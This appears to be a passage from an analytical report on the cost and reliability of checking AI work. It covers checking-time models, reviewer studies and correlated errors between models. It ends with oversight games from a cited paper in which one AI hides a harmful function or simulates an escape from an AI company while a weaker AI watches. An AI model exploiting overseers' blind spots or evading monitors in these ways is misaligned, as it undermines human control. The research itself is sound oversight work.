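Work can also look uncheckable because nobody has yet produced a good attempt at it. One researcher asked 12 models, released over about three years, to reproduce an experiment from a 2018 AI safety paper. In the experiment, two programs debate which digit an image shows, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. They take turns revealing pixels to a judge, which sees only six in total. The researcher listed 14 requirements for a correct reproduction and counted how many each model met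 in each of three attempts.

Almost every attempt before GPT-5 failed when graded simply as right or wrong, so the ability seemed to arrive suddenly. But the number of requirements met had been rising since GPT-3.5. GPT-3 went off task almost at once, GPT-4 Turbo filled the difficult parts with placeholders, and o1 built a real version of the debate in one of its three attempts. All three of GPT-5.6's attempts substantially reproduced the experiment. In 2023, the same 14 requirements would have barely distinguished one attempt from another, and the task might have seemed impossible to grade automatically. The researcher concluded that the quality of the attempts, rather than the task itself, had been the obstacle to grading.

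This is a fair reply to anyone who calls a kind of work uncheckable after seeing only bad examples of it, but it is less clear how far the reply extends. The experiment covers a single task with a published answer, so someone who understood the paper could list what a correct version needed. Nobody can write such a list for a new research direction, however good the attempts become.

The experiment also suggests that better attempts can take longer to check. A reviewer could reject GPT-3's code at a glance. Some attempts by GPT-4.1 and o3 looked mostly correct but contained subtle errors, such as a missing minus sign on the lying debater's turns, which made the two opponents cooperate. The reviewer would have to follow the game's logic line by line to find that error. Checking time therefore depends on the quality of the output as well as on the task, and the task's length would not have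 predicted this difference.

### The checking elasticity

The direct way to find out whether doing time predicts checking time is to measure both for many tasks and fit a line through their logarithms:

log C = a + e · log D + u

C is checking time and D is doing time. The constant a sets the general level of the line, and u is how far a particular task departs from it. The slope e is the *checking elasticity*, the percentage by which checking time rises when doing time rises by 1%. If e is 1, checking time grows in proportion to doing time, so the checking ratio stays constant. If e is below 1, the ratio falls as tasks get longer, and if e is zero, task length has no effect on checking time.

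Suppose a one-hour task takes 15 minutes to check. The table shows how long it would then take to check longer tasks under four possible elasticities. All the figures are illustrative.

| Checking elasticity | Checking an 8-hour task | Checking a 40-hour task | Checking ratio at 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 min | 15 min | 0.006 |
| 0.5 | 42 min | 1 h 35 min | 0.04 |
| 1 | 2 h | 10 h | 0.25 |
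| 1.2 | 3 h | 21 h | 0.52 |

How well task length predicts checking time depends on both the elasticity and how far individual tasks lie from the line. Suppose the elasticity is exactly 1, but tasks typically differ from the prediction by a factor of three in either direction. An eight-hour task with a predicted checking time of two hours could then easily take anywhere from 14 minutes to 17 hours to check. Length would be a good guide to how checking time changes overall, but not to how long a particular task will take to check.

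That spread also raises the total checking time. A line fitted to logarithms predicts how long a typical check takes, but a few very slow checks pull the average above that. With the same factor of three, and logarithms that follow a bell curve, the average check takes about 1.8 times as long as the typical one. If a typical check takes two hours, a manager who budgets 200 hours for a hundred tasks would need about 366.

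### Why length might still be a good guide

There is strong reason to expect checking time to rise with doing time, because longer work usually has more output to read and more decisions to review. If a person makes ten significant choices per hour and a reviewer spends a minute on each, checking time grows in proportion to doing time. The developers who complained of oversized pull requests described something similar.

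The choices in a long task also depend on one another. METR's typical long task is like debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals problems that make sense only to someone who knows what came before. A reviewer can't divide this work among ten colleagues as easily as a pile of separate answers. If she has to consider how every pair of choices interacts, going from 10 choices to 20 raises the number of pairs from 45 to 190. Checking time would then roughly quadruple when the task doubled in length, an elasticity of about 2.

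Reusable tests and certificates have the opposite effect, as does the fixed time any check takes. Suppose a reviewer needs ten minutes to open an output and remember what she asked for, plus six minutes for every hour of human work it replaces. A one-hour task takes 16 minutes to check, an eight-hour task 58 minutes and a 40-hour task 250 minutes. Between one and eight hours, the elasticity is about 0.62. Someone who extended that line would predict 157 minutes for the 40-hour task instead of 250. Because the line may bend, estimating it requires the kind of flexible fit that Nguyen and Fithian applied to AI difficulty, and data from tasks as long as those the overseer plans to delegate.

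Fitting a single line to all kinds of work can also mislead. Suppose a company's short tasks are mostly data cleaning, which is quick to check, and its long ones are mostly market analysis, which is slow to check. The combined data would show checking time rising steeply with task length, even if long data-cleaning jobs took no longer to check than short ones. A manager who plans to delegate longer data-cleaning jobs needs the slope for data cleaning alone. An analyst can estimate it by giving each kind of work its own constant in the equation, and its own slope where there are enough tasks.

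### Why benchmark suites can't settle the question

Most tasks in current suites were chosen partly because a program can grade them. METR noted in its comparison of domains that benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score. Naam argues that this biases benchmarks towards clear-cut work, even within computer science.

He supports this with the gap he calculated between benchmark performance and work inside AI companies. For the leading models on 1 September 2026, he estimates a benchmark horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success, compared with horizons of about 12 minutes from OpenAI's internal data and about nine minutes from Google's. He extrapolated the benchmark figure from a general index of AI capability, so it is not a METR measurement. Greenblatt had estimated that the gap between METR's suite and ordinary tasks at AI companies was only a factor of two or three, though he was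 discussing 50% horizons and earlier models. Tasks that nobody could complete as assigned might explain some of the difference. If 15% of a company's tasks are like that, an AI has to succeed at 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall.

That gap, whatever its size, concerns success. Selecting tasks that are easy to grade distorts the checking elasticity more directly, because it selects the data by the quantity being studied. Suppose the true elasticity is 1, the typical checking ratio is 0.25, and tasks vary by a factor of three around the line. If a benchmark's creators keep only tasks that a person could check within half an hour, they will keep about 74% of one-hour tasks but only 10% of eight-hour tasks. Among the tasks they keep, a typical one-hour task takes ten minutes to check and a typical eight-hour task takes 20. Fitting a line to those two points would give an elasticity of about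 0.3, which would make long tasks seem to need much less checking time for their length than they really do.

Real benchmark creators select tasks that can be graded automatically, not tasks that a person can check within half an hour. The two groups probably overlap, because work that a program can grade usually has a definite standard that a person can also apply quickly. Paying people to time their checks of METR's existing tasks would therefore show how checking time rises with task length, but would probably understate the rise for ordinary work.

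GDPval largely avoids this problem because experts grade its tasks by hand, and OpenAI already has the doing and grading times it would need to fit the line. The standard error of the slope (the elasticity) is roughly s / (w√n), where s is the spread of tasks around the line, w is the spread of doing times (both in logarithms) and n is the number of tasks. If the two spreads were equal, 220 tasks would give the elasticity to within about 0.13 in either direction, enough to tell 0 from 1 easily. However, graders also write explanations, and if these took half an hour whatever the task, the measured slope would be shallower than it is for a reviewer who only has to say yes or no.

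The times that METR's maintainers recorded would be less informative because they cover 95 software issues, most of them fairly small. If the spread in doing times were only half the scatter of checking times around the fitted line, the elasticity estimate would have a margin of error of about 0.4 in either direction, and 0.6 would be hard to tell from 1. A wide range of task lengths improves the estimate more than a large number of similar tasks does.

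### Errors that would distort the result

Errors in measuring how long tasks take to do make the estimated elasticity too low. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis implies that people's times on the same METR task typically differ by a factor of about 2.3. If the true doing times vary by a factor of four around their average and researchers time one person per task, an elasticity of 1 would appear as about 0.73. Timing three people per task would raise it to about 0.89. A low elasticity based on single timings or rough estimates might therefore mostly reflect measurement error.

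Timing the same person doing and checking a task creates a different problem, because someone who works slowly will probably be slow at both. The two times will then rise together even if the tasks themselves aren't the cause. Researchers can avoid this by having different people do and check each task, which also prevents the checker from remembering her own solution.

Reviewers sometimes give up on a check before reaching a verdict. If a reviewer stops checking a proposed research direction after three hours, the full check would have taken at least that long. Dropping such cases would remove the most time-consuming checks from the data, much as leaving out people's failed attempts makes METR's long tasks look shorter. Standard statistical methods can account for unfinished checks by treating the time spent as a minimum, but only if the study records those checks.

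The slope may also change with the AI that produced the work. An overseer who timed her checks of GPT-3's attempts at the debate experiment would have found that she could reject such code in seconds. That estimate would have been useless for the later attempts with the missing minus sign, even though the task and the time needed to do it were the same.

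## Deciding how much checking an error rate and its stakes require

The studies of checking so far measured how long people spent on it, not how long they should have spent. A reviewer can stop after two minutes and accept the risk, or keep reading all afternoon. The right amount depends on how often the AI is wrong, how hard its errors are to find and how serious a missed error would be. Lijo combines these quantities in a small mathematical model that gives a checking time in minutes.

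### When another minute stops being worthwhile

Let q be the chance that an AI's draft contains a defect. If it does, the chance that a reviewer finds the defect within V minutes is

1 − exp(−V/k)

where k is the average time it takes to find a defect that is there. If k is five minutes, she has a 63% chance of finding it within five minutes, 86% within ten and 95% within 15. Lijo takes this curve from the search theory that B. O. Koopman developed for the US Navy in the 1940s.

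A defect that she finds costs R minutes to repair. One that she misses costs c minutes later, when somebody has to undo the damage, and c is larger than R. The average cost of a draft, leaving out the time spent on prompting and waiting, is

V + q × [(1 − exp(−V/k)) × R + exp(−V/k) × c]

To find the best V, consider what one more minute of checking would achieve. After V minutes, the chance that the draft still has an undiscovered defect is q × exp(−V/k). If the defect is there, another minute finds it with a probability of about 1/k, and finding it saves c − R minutes. The extra minute is therefore worth spending only while the chance of an undiscovered defect is above

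q₀ = k / (c − R)

If the AI's error rate is already below this threshold, checking isn't worth starting. If it is above, the reviewer should continue until the remaining risk has fallen to q₀, which takes

V = k × ln(q/q₀)

In Lijo's example, k is five minutes, a repair takes ten minutes and a missed defect costs 600 minutes, or ten hours. The threshold is 5/590, about 0.85%. The formulas then give:

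| AI's error rate | Best checking time | Chance of finding a defect that is there | Escaped defects per 1,000 drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20.4 min | 98% | 8.5 |
| 10% | 12.3 min | 92% | 8.5 |
| 2% | 4.3 min | 58% | 8.5 |
| 1% | 0.8 min | 15% | 8.5 |
| 0.5% | None | 0% | 5 |

When an AI's error rate falls from 10% to 1%, the reviewer saves 11.5 minutes per draft, but just as many defects escape because she always stops checking at the same remaining risk. Fewer defects escape only once the error rate falls below 0.85%, at which point she no longer checks drafts at all.

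Making defects easier to find reduces escapes much sooner. If having the AI put a source beside every figure halved k to 2.5 minutes, the threshold would halve too. At a 10% error rate, checking would take 7.9 minutes instead of 12.3, and about four defects per thousand drafts would escape instead of eight or nine.

### What a time horizon leaves out

A time horizon does not include k, c or R. METR's curve gives at most an estimate of q, from the success rate at each task length, and that estimate averages over tasks, some of which the AI may find very easy and others impossible.

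The illustrative AI with an eight-hour horizon was wrong on about 14% of one-hour tasks. With k still at five minutes and R at ten, the threshold is 25% if a missed error wastes half an hour. The AI's error rate is below that, so checking its output isn't worth the time. If a missed error wastes ten hours, the best checking time is 14 minutes, and if it wastes 100 hours, almost 26. With 100 hours at stake and errors that take an hour to find, the formula gives a checking time of two hours and 38 minutes. A person could do the task in one hour, so she would probably be better off not delegating it.

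Even the error rate can be a poor guide to how much review a system needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, humans had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's.

### The cost of trusting an AI too much

Suppose the AI is wrong 10% of the time but the reviewer believes it is wrong 1% of the time. In Lijo's example, the reviewer then checks each draft for less than a minute instead of 12. She appears to save about 12 minutes per draft, including the time she no longer spends on repairs. But about 85 defects per thousand drafts escape instead of eight or nine. Including the time someone later spends dealing with them, each draft takes 33.5 minutes more on average than it would have with proper checking.

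In general, underestimating the error rate by a factor of m adds k × (m − 1 − ln m) minutes per draft, provided the reviewer still checks a little. Overestimating it by a factor of ten adds only about seven minutes in the example, so a reviewer who is unsure of the error rate should lean towards a high estimate.

She may well be unsure. Respondents in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) wanted to know how often AI is wrong and exactly how to check it.

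An overseer who doesn't know how long an escaped defect takes to fix can still calculate the *break-even defect cost*, which is the time saved per task divided by the extra escaped defects per task. If a tool saves 18 minutes per task and lets through three more defects per hundred tasks, the break-even cost is 18/0.03, or 600 minutes. The tool is worth using if a defect takes less time than that to fix. For the reviewer who believed the 1% error rate, the break-even cost is about 160 minutes, far below the 600 minutes a defect really takes to fix. The 47 minutes Lijo calculated for the management consultants is also a break-even defect cost.

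### How many clean audits it takes to stop checking

An overseer needs evidence that the error rate is below q₀ before she can safely stop checking. Lijo uses the standard statistical rule that if n thorough audits find no defects, the overseer can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/n. She therefore needs about 3/q₀ clean audits, or 352 in the example. Kwa's estimate that a 99% time horizon needs about 300 tasks in each band of task length fits the same rule.

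Even an AI whose true error rate is half the threshold has only about a 22% chance of producing the 352 clean drafts in a row needed to pass the test. Higher stakes make the test longer. If a missed defect means losing 100 hours instead of ten, the overseer needs almost 3,600 clean audits. The audits must also cover the kind of work she plans to stop checking. An auditor who overlooks defects will approve an AI that isn't good enough.

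### An experiment on AI reviewers

Lijo tested two of the model's predictions on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5. The reviewer checked one-page briefs, each containing nine figures from three companies' financial filings. The filings were newer than the AI's training data, and Lijo planted one wrong figure in some of the briefs, such as a number with two digits swapped. The reviewer could look up one line of a filing at a time. Lijo instructed it to count each lookup as three minutes and each missed error as ten hours, so checking all nine figures was worthwhile if the error rate was above 4.5%.

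When Lijo told the reviewer the true error rate, it checked more as the rate rose. In 96% of these reviews, it looked up either none of the nine figures or all of them, whereas the formula predicts a gradual increase. At a 2% error rate, it looked up none in about three quarters of reviews, and from 10% upwards it looked up all nine in every review.

Lijo then gave the reviewer briefs with a 30% error rate and said the rate was 3%. The reviewer looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the final briefs kept a wrong figure. When it had the true rate, it looked something up in all 40 reviews, and no wrong figure survived. Using the time values in its instructions, the false rate saved about 21 minutes of checking per brief but lost 135 minutes to errors. The saving and the loss would have been equal if each defect had taken about 95 minutes to deal with.

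The AI reviewer corrected every wrong figure that its lookups exposed, and all the errors it missed came from reviews that never looked at the relevant line. Warning it to treat the stated 3% error rate as unverified barely helped. In 26 of the 40 reviews with that warning, it called the rate unverified but still checked nothing.

These percentages are not estimates for human reviewers, because the experiment covers one AI on one kind of task, with planted errors and costs written into its instructions. The AI that drafted the briefs made no mistakes of its own in 140 attempts, so Lijo couldn't test how well the reviewer caught natural ones. At those costs, about 67 clean audits would have justified skipping review, so the 140 briefs were probably not worth reviewing.

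### When the assumptions fail

Lijo is an independent researcher, and the paper has no new data on people. The model assumes that a draft has at most one defect that matters, that every repair works, and that the reviewer never mistakes good work for bad. If a draft can have several defects and the reviewer finds each one independently, the formula still holds with q as the average number of defects per draft. In the example, an average of three would require about 29 minutes of checking.

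The shape of the detection curve matters more. When Lijo replaced the exponential curve with two alternatives, checking time no longer followed the logarithm of the error rate, and the rate of escaped defects was no longer constant. But over-trust still made the work faster and worse in 11 of 12 comparisons, so an overseer can rely on that result more than on any particular number of minutes.

The model also assumes that the reviewer cares about the full loss from a missed defect, although that loss often falls on somebody else. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, analyse a similar model in which a worker and her employer bear different losses. They find that a small difference in how well workers check can lead one of them not to check at all, and that even workers with no bias or mistaken beliefs can check too little. Suppose that in Lijo's example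 only 60 of the 600 minutes lost to a missed defect are the reviewer's own. Her own threshold is then 10%, so she has no reason to check an AI with a 10% error rate, while her employer would want her to spend 12 minutes on each draft.

Rarer failures may also each take more labour, as Kwa warns in the METR note. The table applies this warning to the example by halving the error rate and making the remaining defects harder to repair or to find. All the figures are illustrative, and the total includes checking, repairs and the later cost of escaped defects.

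| Change | Error rate | k | R | Best checking time | Escaped defects per 1,000 drafts | Total cost per draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original AI | 10% | 5 min | 10 min | 12.3 min | 8.5 | 18.3 min |
| Half as many errors | 5% | 5 min | 10 min | 8.9 min | 8.5 | 14.4 min |
| Repairs take twice as long | 5% | 5 min | 20 min | 8.8 min | 8.6 | 14.8 min |
| Repairs take ten times as long | 5% | 5 min | 100 min | 8.0 min | 10 | 18.0 min |
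| Defects take twice as long to find | 5% | 10 min | 10 min | 10.8 min | 17 | 21.3 min |
| Defects take six times as long to find | 5% | 30 min | 10 min | None | 50 | 30.0 min |

Repairs would have to take about ten times as long to cancel the benefit of halving the error rate. But if the remaining defects take twice as long to find, the better AI costs more overall than the original and lets through twice as many defects. If they take six times as long, checking is no longer worthwhile and every defect escapes. An overseer who saw only that checking time had fallen might then conclude that the AI had become easy to supervise. Kwa did not measure how much harder the remaining failures get, so nobody knows which row is realistic.

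### How people check

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people a coding agent and six short programming tasks each. On two tasks, the agent's code passed the visible tests but contained a hidden defect. The instructions said that the tests covered only basic functionality. Participants missed 43 of 71 hidden defects, and in 34 of those 43 cases they rated their confidence that the code was right at four or five out of five.

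The people checking the work spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. This is consistent with longer checking finding more defects, but it is weak evidence for any particular curve relating checking time to detection, because the 10.8 minutes includes time spent fixing the defect.

What people checked mattered as well as how long they spent. In one task, code meant to total a customer's charges ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example any number of times would not reveal this, but one test of a charge with an equal refund would. Participants checked beyond the required tests in 65 of the 71 cases, but their own tests produced evidence of the defect in only 35, and in five of those they didn't recognise it.

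Defects that no amount of checking can expose undermine the prediction that a better AI saves time without improving the work. If a reviewer could find only half of all defects, however long she checked, about 5.8% of drafts in Lijo's example would reach users with a defect at a 10% error rate, and about 3.3% at a 5% rate. A better AI would immediately reduce escaped defects because it would make fewer of the errors she can't see.

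Some participants may have had good reason to check lightly. One told Dissanayake and colleagues that the tasks felt low-stakes and that they would have given a serious task more attention. Paying people for accuracy does seem to help. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), access to AI advice that was usually wrong made people more confident and less accurate. When they were paid for accuracy, they followed the advice less often and got more answers right.

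An older field experiment directly tested whether people check a better AI less. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 recruiters to screen job applications, gave some an AI that was about 85% accurate and others one that was about 75% accurate, and told both groups how accurate their AI was. Recruiters with the better AI spent about 19 seconds on each application, compared with about 30 for those with the worse AI, but they did not make better decisions. The paper concludes that recruiters with the worse AI made better decisions. However, when decisions were scored simply as right or wrong, the difference was one percentage point and could easily be chance. The difference was larger, but still of borderline statistical significance, on a scale that took the recruiters' confidence into account.

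The recruiters with the better AI were right about 74% of the time, so they would have done better by accepting every recommendation. Lijo's model can't produce this result because its reviewers never reject good work. The recruiters' result also complicates the worry that people trust AI too much. According to *Transparent systems, opaque results*, research on automated diagnosis generally finds that people rely more on a system as it becomes more reliable, but not as much more as the improvement warrants.

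Rare errors are harder to catch for reasons that have little to do with trust. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched images for a target. When the share of images containing a target fell from 50% to 1%, the share of targets people missed rose from 7% to 30%. In a thousand images, the number of missed targets would therefore fall from 35 to about 3, rather than to the 0.7 expected if the miss rate had stayed at 7%.

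Lijo's model also predicts that a reviewer will miss a larger share of rare defects, because she sensibly spends less time looking for them. The experiments suggest additional causes. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled results from 29 publications and found that people become much more reluctant to report a target when targets are rare, with no significant change in their ability to recognise one. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, so the true shift may be smaller. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute the misses to lapses of attention instead. Searching an image differs from reading a contract, but a reviewer who has approved 200 sound drafts in a row could plausibly become both less attentive and more reluctant to report a defect.

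Dissanayake and colleagues found a hint of the same thing in code review. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct output came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so it could be due to chance.

A second reviewer doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) analysed data from students who looked for cancerous cells in images. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, students missed 51.1% of them on average, and a majority vote of seven did worse than one student. If most reviewers miss an error, the vote will usually miss it too. Letting any single reviewer reject the work would catch more errors but would also cause more false alarms.

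In a field experiment by Epping and colleagues, people labelling cell images for a medical platform received feedback on some images whose answers were already known. When half of those images showed cancerous cells, instead of the true 20%, people missed fewer cancerous cells in the rest of their work. An overseer could try the same with AI output by mixing drafts with known errors into the queue and telling reviewers afterwards which ones they missed, although the reviewers would probably also start to reject more good drafts.

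## Allowing for AI help with checking

Checking time depends on the reviewer's tools as well as on the task. In an invented example, an analyst checks an AI-written market report containing 60 numbers and takes two minutes to trace each one to its source, for a total of two hours. The next report is twice as long and has 120 numbers, but a second AI has put the relevant source passage beside each one, so she needs only 20 seconds per number and finishes in 40 minutes. A line fitted through her two timings would give a negative checking elasticity, because checking time fell by two thirds while task length doubled.

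An AI can also write tests, summarise a long set of changes or criticise a draft. The idea dates back to at least 2022, when Saunders and colleagues published *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. An overseer needs to know how much time this help saves her and whether she misses more errors when she uses it, but few studies measure both.

### A court experiment that measured time and errors

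One that does is from debt collection. If a person who is sued over a debt doesn't respond, a court can grant a default judgment after checking that the creditor's papers meet the legal requirements. Staff at the Superior Court of Los Angeles have about four minutes per case. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment and found that 4% had defects that should have prevented it entirely.

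They then trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and asked each to review 12 cases against seven requirements. Some of the students, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that recommended an answer for each requirement and quoted the lines of the filing that supported it. These students took about 37 seconds per requirement, compared with 49 for the others, saving about a minute and a half per case, and were right 5.3 percentage points more often.

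The published detection rates imply that unaided students missed about 22 of 89 defects and students with the assistant missed about 14. Most of that improvement came from one requirement, comparing the amounts claimed in two documents, where misses fell from seven to one. The assistant did more to prevent false alarms. Across the five requirements that had any defects, students wrongly rejected filings roughly 130 times without it and 70 times with it.

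The time saved varied with the student's task. The assistant saved 34% of the time on finding and confirming the date of the last payment, which meant searching many pages. It saved 18% on tracing who had owned the debt, which takes more reasoning, and 7% where the evidence was in one known place, but neither of these last two savings was statistically significant. An overseer could reasonably expect quoted sources to reduce the time spent searching for evidence more than the time spent reasoning about it.

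The students were new to the job, and they were checking creditors' filings rather than an AI's work. The website marked any requirement still unanswered after ten minutes as satisfied, so the unaided group may have missed some problems because they hadn't finished checking. Students who used the assistant caught most of its mistakes, but they accepted a few wrong recommendations on questions that unaided students had answered correctly.

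### Three studies of people checking a web agent

The results were less encouraging when people checked an AI agent's work. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. The agent, Magentic-UI, browses the web and records its steps in text and screenshots.

In the first study, participants supervised the agent on three tasks at once and could step in at any time. The agent had to put a pizza in an online basket, list all the tuna appetisers on a recipe site, and work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Among completed attempts, the final result was wrong in 1 of 9 for the pizza, 5 of 10 for the recipes and 10 of 12 for the aquarium. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only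 three participants noticed, and none of them got the right answer. Many participants found the record of steps too long and repetitive to review.

The second study tried three shorter ways of presenting that record: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a written summary with links to evidence, and a specification listing what a correct answer had to satisfy and what the agent had assumed. Participants judged finished answers, two wrong and one right for each design. They recognised 39% of the wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the linked summary and 65% with the specification. Checking with the specification also took the longest, at nearly nine minutes per answer overall, against about six and a half with the others. Each design had its own tasks, which may account for some of these differences. But people who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable,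 which may help explain why the flowchart did badly.

For the third study, the researchers built the specification into the full record, so that clicking on a requirement showed the relevant step and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary one. Half the answers were wrong.

| | Ordinary interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
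| Average time per answer | 233 s | 221 s |
| Average time when the participant found the error | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence when the participant missed the error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

People found errors about 41 seconds faster with the new interface, but there were so few participants that the true saving could plausibly be zero. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report no meaningful effect on accuracy. The published averages imply that participants missed 11 of 24 wrong answers with either interface, and that the gain of four percentage points in accuracy came entirely from two right answers that people had rejected with the old one.

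The rise in confidence is a reason for caution when using reviewers' confidence to decide which work needs a second look. The interface may have caused the rise directly, because it showed a green tick when the agent wrongly recorded that it had met a requirement. The researchers also wrote the annotations by hand. An AI that generated them would make mistakes of its own.

A larger experiment found a similar weakness in a different kind of help. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) took questions on which GPT-5-mini was unsure and showed people its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the 37.7% that the AI scored alone. Overseers most need to do better on questions where the AI's suggestion is wrong. People gained 5.3 points on those questions, which could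 be chance, compared with 17.4 points where the suggestion was right.

Splitting each question into parts and sending people only the parts the AI was unsure of raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about long texts, but had no effect on accuracy in three tests of detecting deception. Xu and colleagues suggest that the AI split up what a conversation was about, which didn't help people judge whether one of the speakers was lying.

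### The time it takes to check the checker

An AI reviewer's comments are also AI output, and somebody has to decide which of them are right. Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, found that developers adopted 16.6% of the code changes suggested by AI reviewers and 56.5% of those suggested by human reviewers. A developer therefore reads about six AI suggestions for each one she uses, compared with fewer than two human suggestions. Some of the rejected suggestions may have been correct but too minor to act on. Adopted AI suggestions also tended to make the code longer and more complicated than adopted human suggestions did, which leaves more to read next time.

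AI reviewers also reject correct code. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports that they sometimes invent requirements, or assume the code has a certain type of bug because that type is common. A field study by Cihan and colleagues, cited in *From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026), found that developers resolved 73.8% of automated comments but that pull requests took longer to close.

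False alarms can cancel out the time an AI critic saves a reviewer. In Lijo's example, where 10% of drafts have a defect, the best checking time is 12.3 minutes. Suppose an AI critic reads each draft first and finds 70% of the defects, and the reviewer confirms and repairs those before starting her own search. That leaves a defect in 3% of drafts, and by the formula her best search time falls to 6.3 minutes. But if the critic also raises two false alarms per draft and each takes her three minutes to dismiss, the extra six minutes bring her total back to 12.3. The figures for the critic are invented.

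She may also dismiss the wrong alarms. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed the verdicts of an AI system that judges teaching videos. They caught 44% of the errors the researchers planted and disputed 10% of the correct verdicts. If five verdicts in a hundred were wrong, an expert with those rates would catch about two of them and dispute nine or ten correct ones.

AI help sometimes adds checking that nobody would otherwise do. Scientists who judged AI-written peer reviews for *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) noted that the AI had read the code behind a paper, which human reviewers usually skip for lack of time. One scientist thought that a problem the AI had found in the code, if real, would make the paper's core data wrong. This kind of help can improve checking but also slow it down, because a person has to confirm findings she would otherwise never have seen.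 One scientist used another AI tool, Claude Code, to do this.

### Errors that the maker and the checker share

Having a second AI check the first one's findings helps only to the extent that the two make different mistakes. Suppose two reviewers each miss 20% of defects. If their misses are unrelated, 4% of defects get past both. If the second misses everything the first does, 20% get past both and the second review catches nothing new. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that AI code review is often close to the second case. Without a separate statement of what the code should do, a model can only compare the code with itself. If it also comes from the same family as the model that wrote the code, it probably has the same blind spots.

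The evidence for shared errors is fairly good. Kim and colleagues found that when two models on one leaderboard both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If a question has three wrong options, chance alone would make them agree a third of the time. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, so the problem may grow as models improve. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), models checked answers to questions about medical images without being told which model had written each answer. The models accepted their own wrong answers more readily than other models' wrong answers, even after the analysis allowed for how lenient each checker was and how easily each model's errors passed.

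Using a different model as the checker helps somewhat. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two fresh reviews by the same model found 42.7% of the errors, while one by the same model and one by another developer's model together found more, but still only 56.7%. However, the mixed pair did not find significantly more errors than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the benefit may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. The study is also small and has a single author.

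Shared errors affect missed defects more than checking time. In the example with the AI critic, suppose the defects it misses are also the subtle ones, which take the reviewer an average of ten minutes to find instead of five. Excluding false alarms, the formula now gives her 5.7 minutes of searching, slightly less than before. But 17 defects per thousand drafts escape, twice as many as when she worked without the critic.

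### Tests that protect a fault

A test can avoid repeating the maker's mistakes if it is written from the requirement rather than from the work. Suppose a shop offers free delivery on orders of £50 or more, but its program charges for delivery on orders of exactly £50. An AI that reads the program and writes tests for it may conclude that this is intended and write a test confirming that a £50 order is charged for delivery. The test passes until somebody corrects the program. It then fails, and a developer has to work out whether the correction or the test is wrong.

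Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, measured how often AI-written tests treat faulty code as correct. They planted faults in 145 past pull requests from three large open-source projects, keeping only faults that the projects' own tests missed and that some test could detect. An AI then wrote tests for the faulty code without seeing the correct version. Depending on the project, 8% to 17% of its tests passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct code, while only 2.4% to 4.8% revealed the fault. Most of the others gave the same result on both versions.

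Ordinary test-writing tools would do even worse, because they keep a test only if it passes on the code they are given. A test that reveals a fault fails on that code, so the tool repairs or discards it. Charoosaei and colleagues had to keep some failing tests to count any that revealed faults. They also followed the fault-enforcing tests through later changes to the projects, and 83% to 91% still protected their fault at the end.

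The faults were artificial and the study assumed a developer who accepts the AI's tests unread, so these rates may not apply to a careful team. The rates still show why a growing number of passing tests is poor evidence that an overseer can check less. She could have an AI that hasn't seen the code write the tests from the requirements, and read the tests herself, much as a mathematician who relies on Lean still has to read the theorem.

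Having an AI write a formal specification twice and comparing the versions takes less work but is a weaker safeguard. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) found that two wrong versions in the same formal language agreed with each other 25.2% of the time on one benchmark and 10.1% on another. Wrong versions in different languages still agreed 21.9% and 5.7% of the time.

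### When the overseer is weaker than the system it oversees

An AI checker may be less capable than the AI whose work it checks, for example because an organisation trusts its older model more. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) studies this with four games in which one AI tries to deceive or evade another that is trying to stop it. In one game, the first AI hides a harmful function in a program and the second looks for it. In another, a judge decides which of two debaters is defending the true answer. The other two are the party game Mafia, in which five villagers try to identify a hidden enemy, and a simulated escape from an AI company.

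Each model plays on both sides and gets a separate score for each, on the Elo scale that chess uses to rate players. The chance that the overseer wins is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

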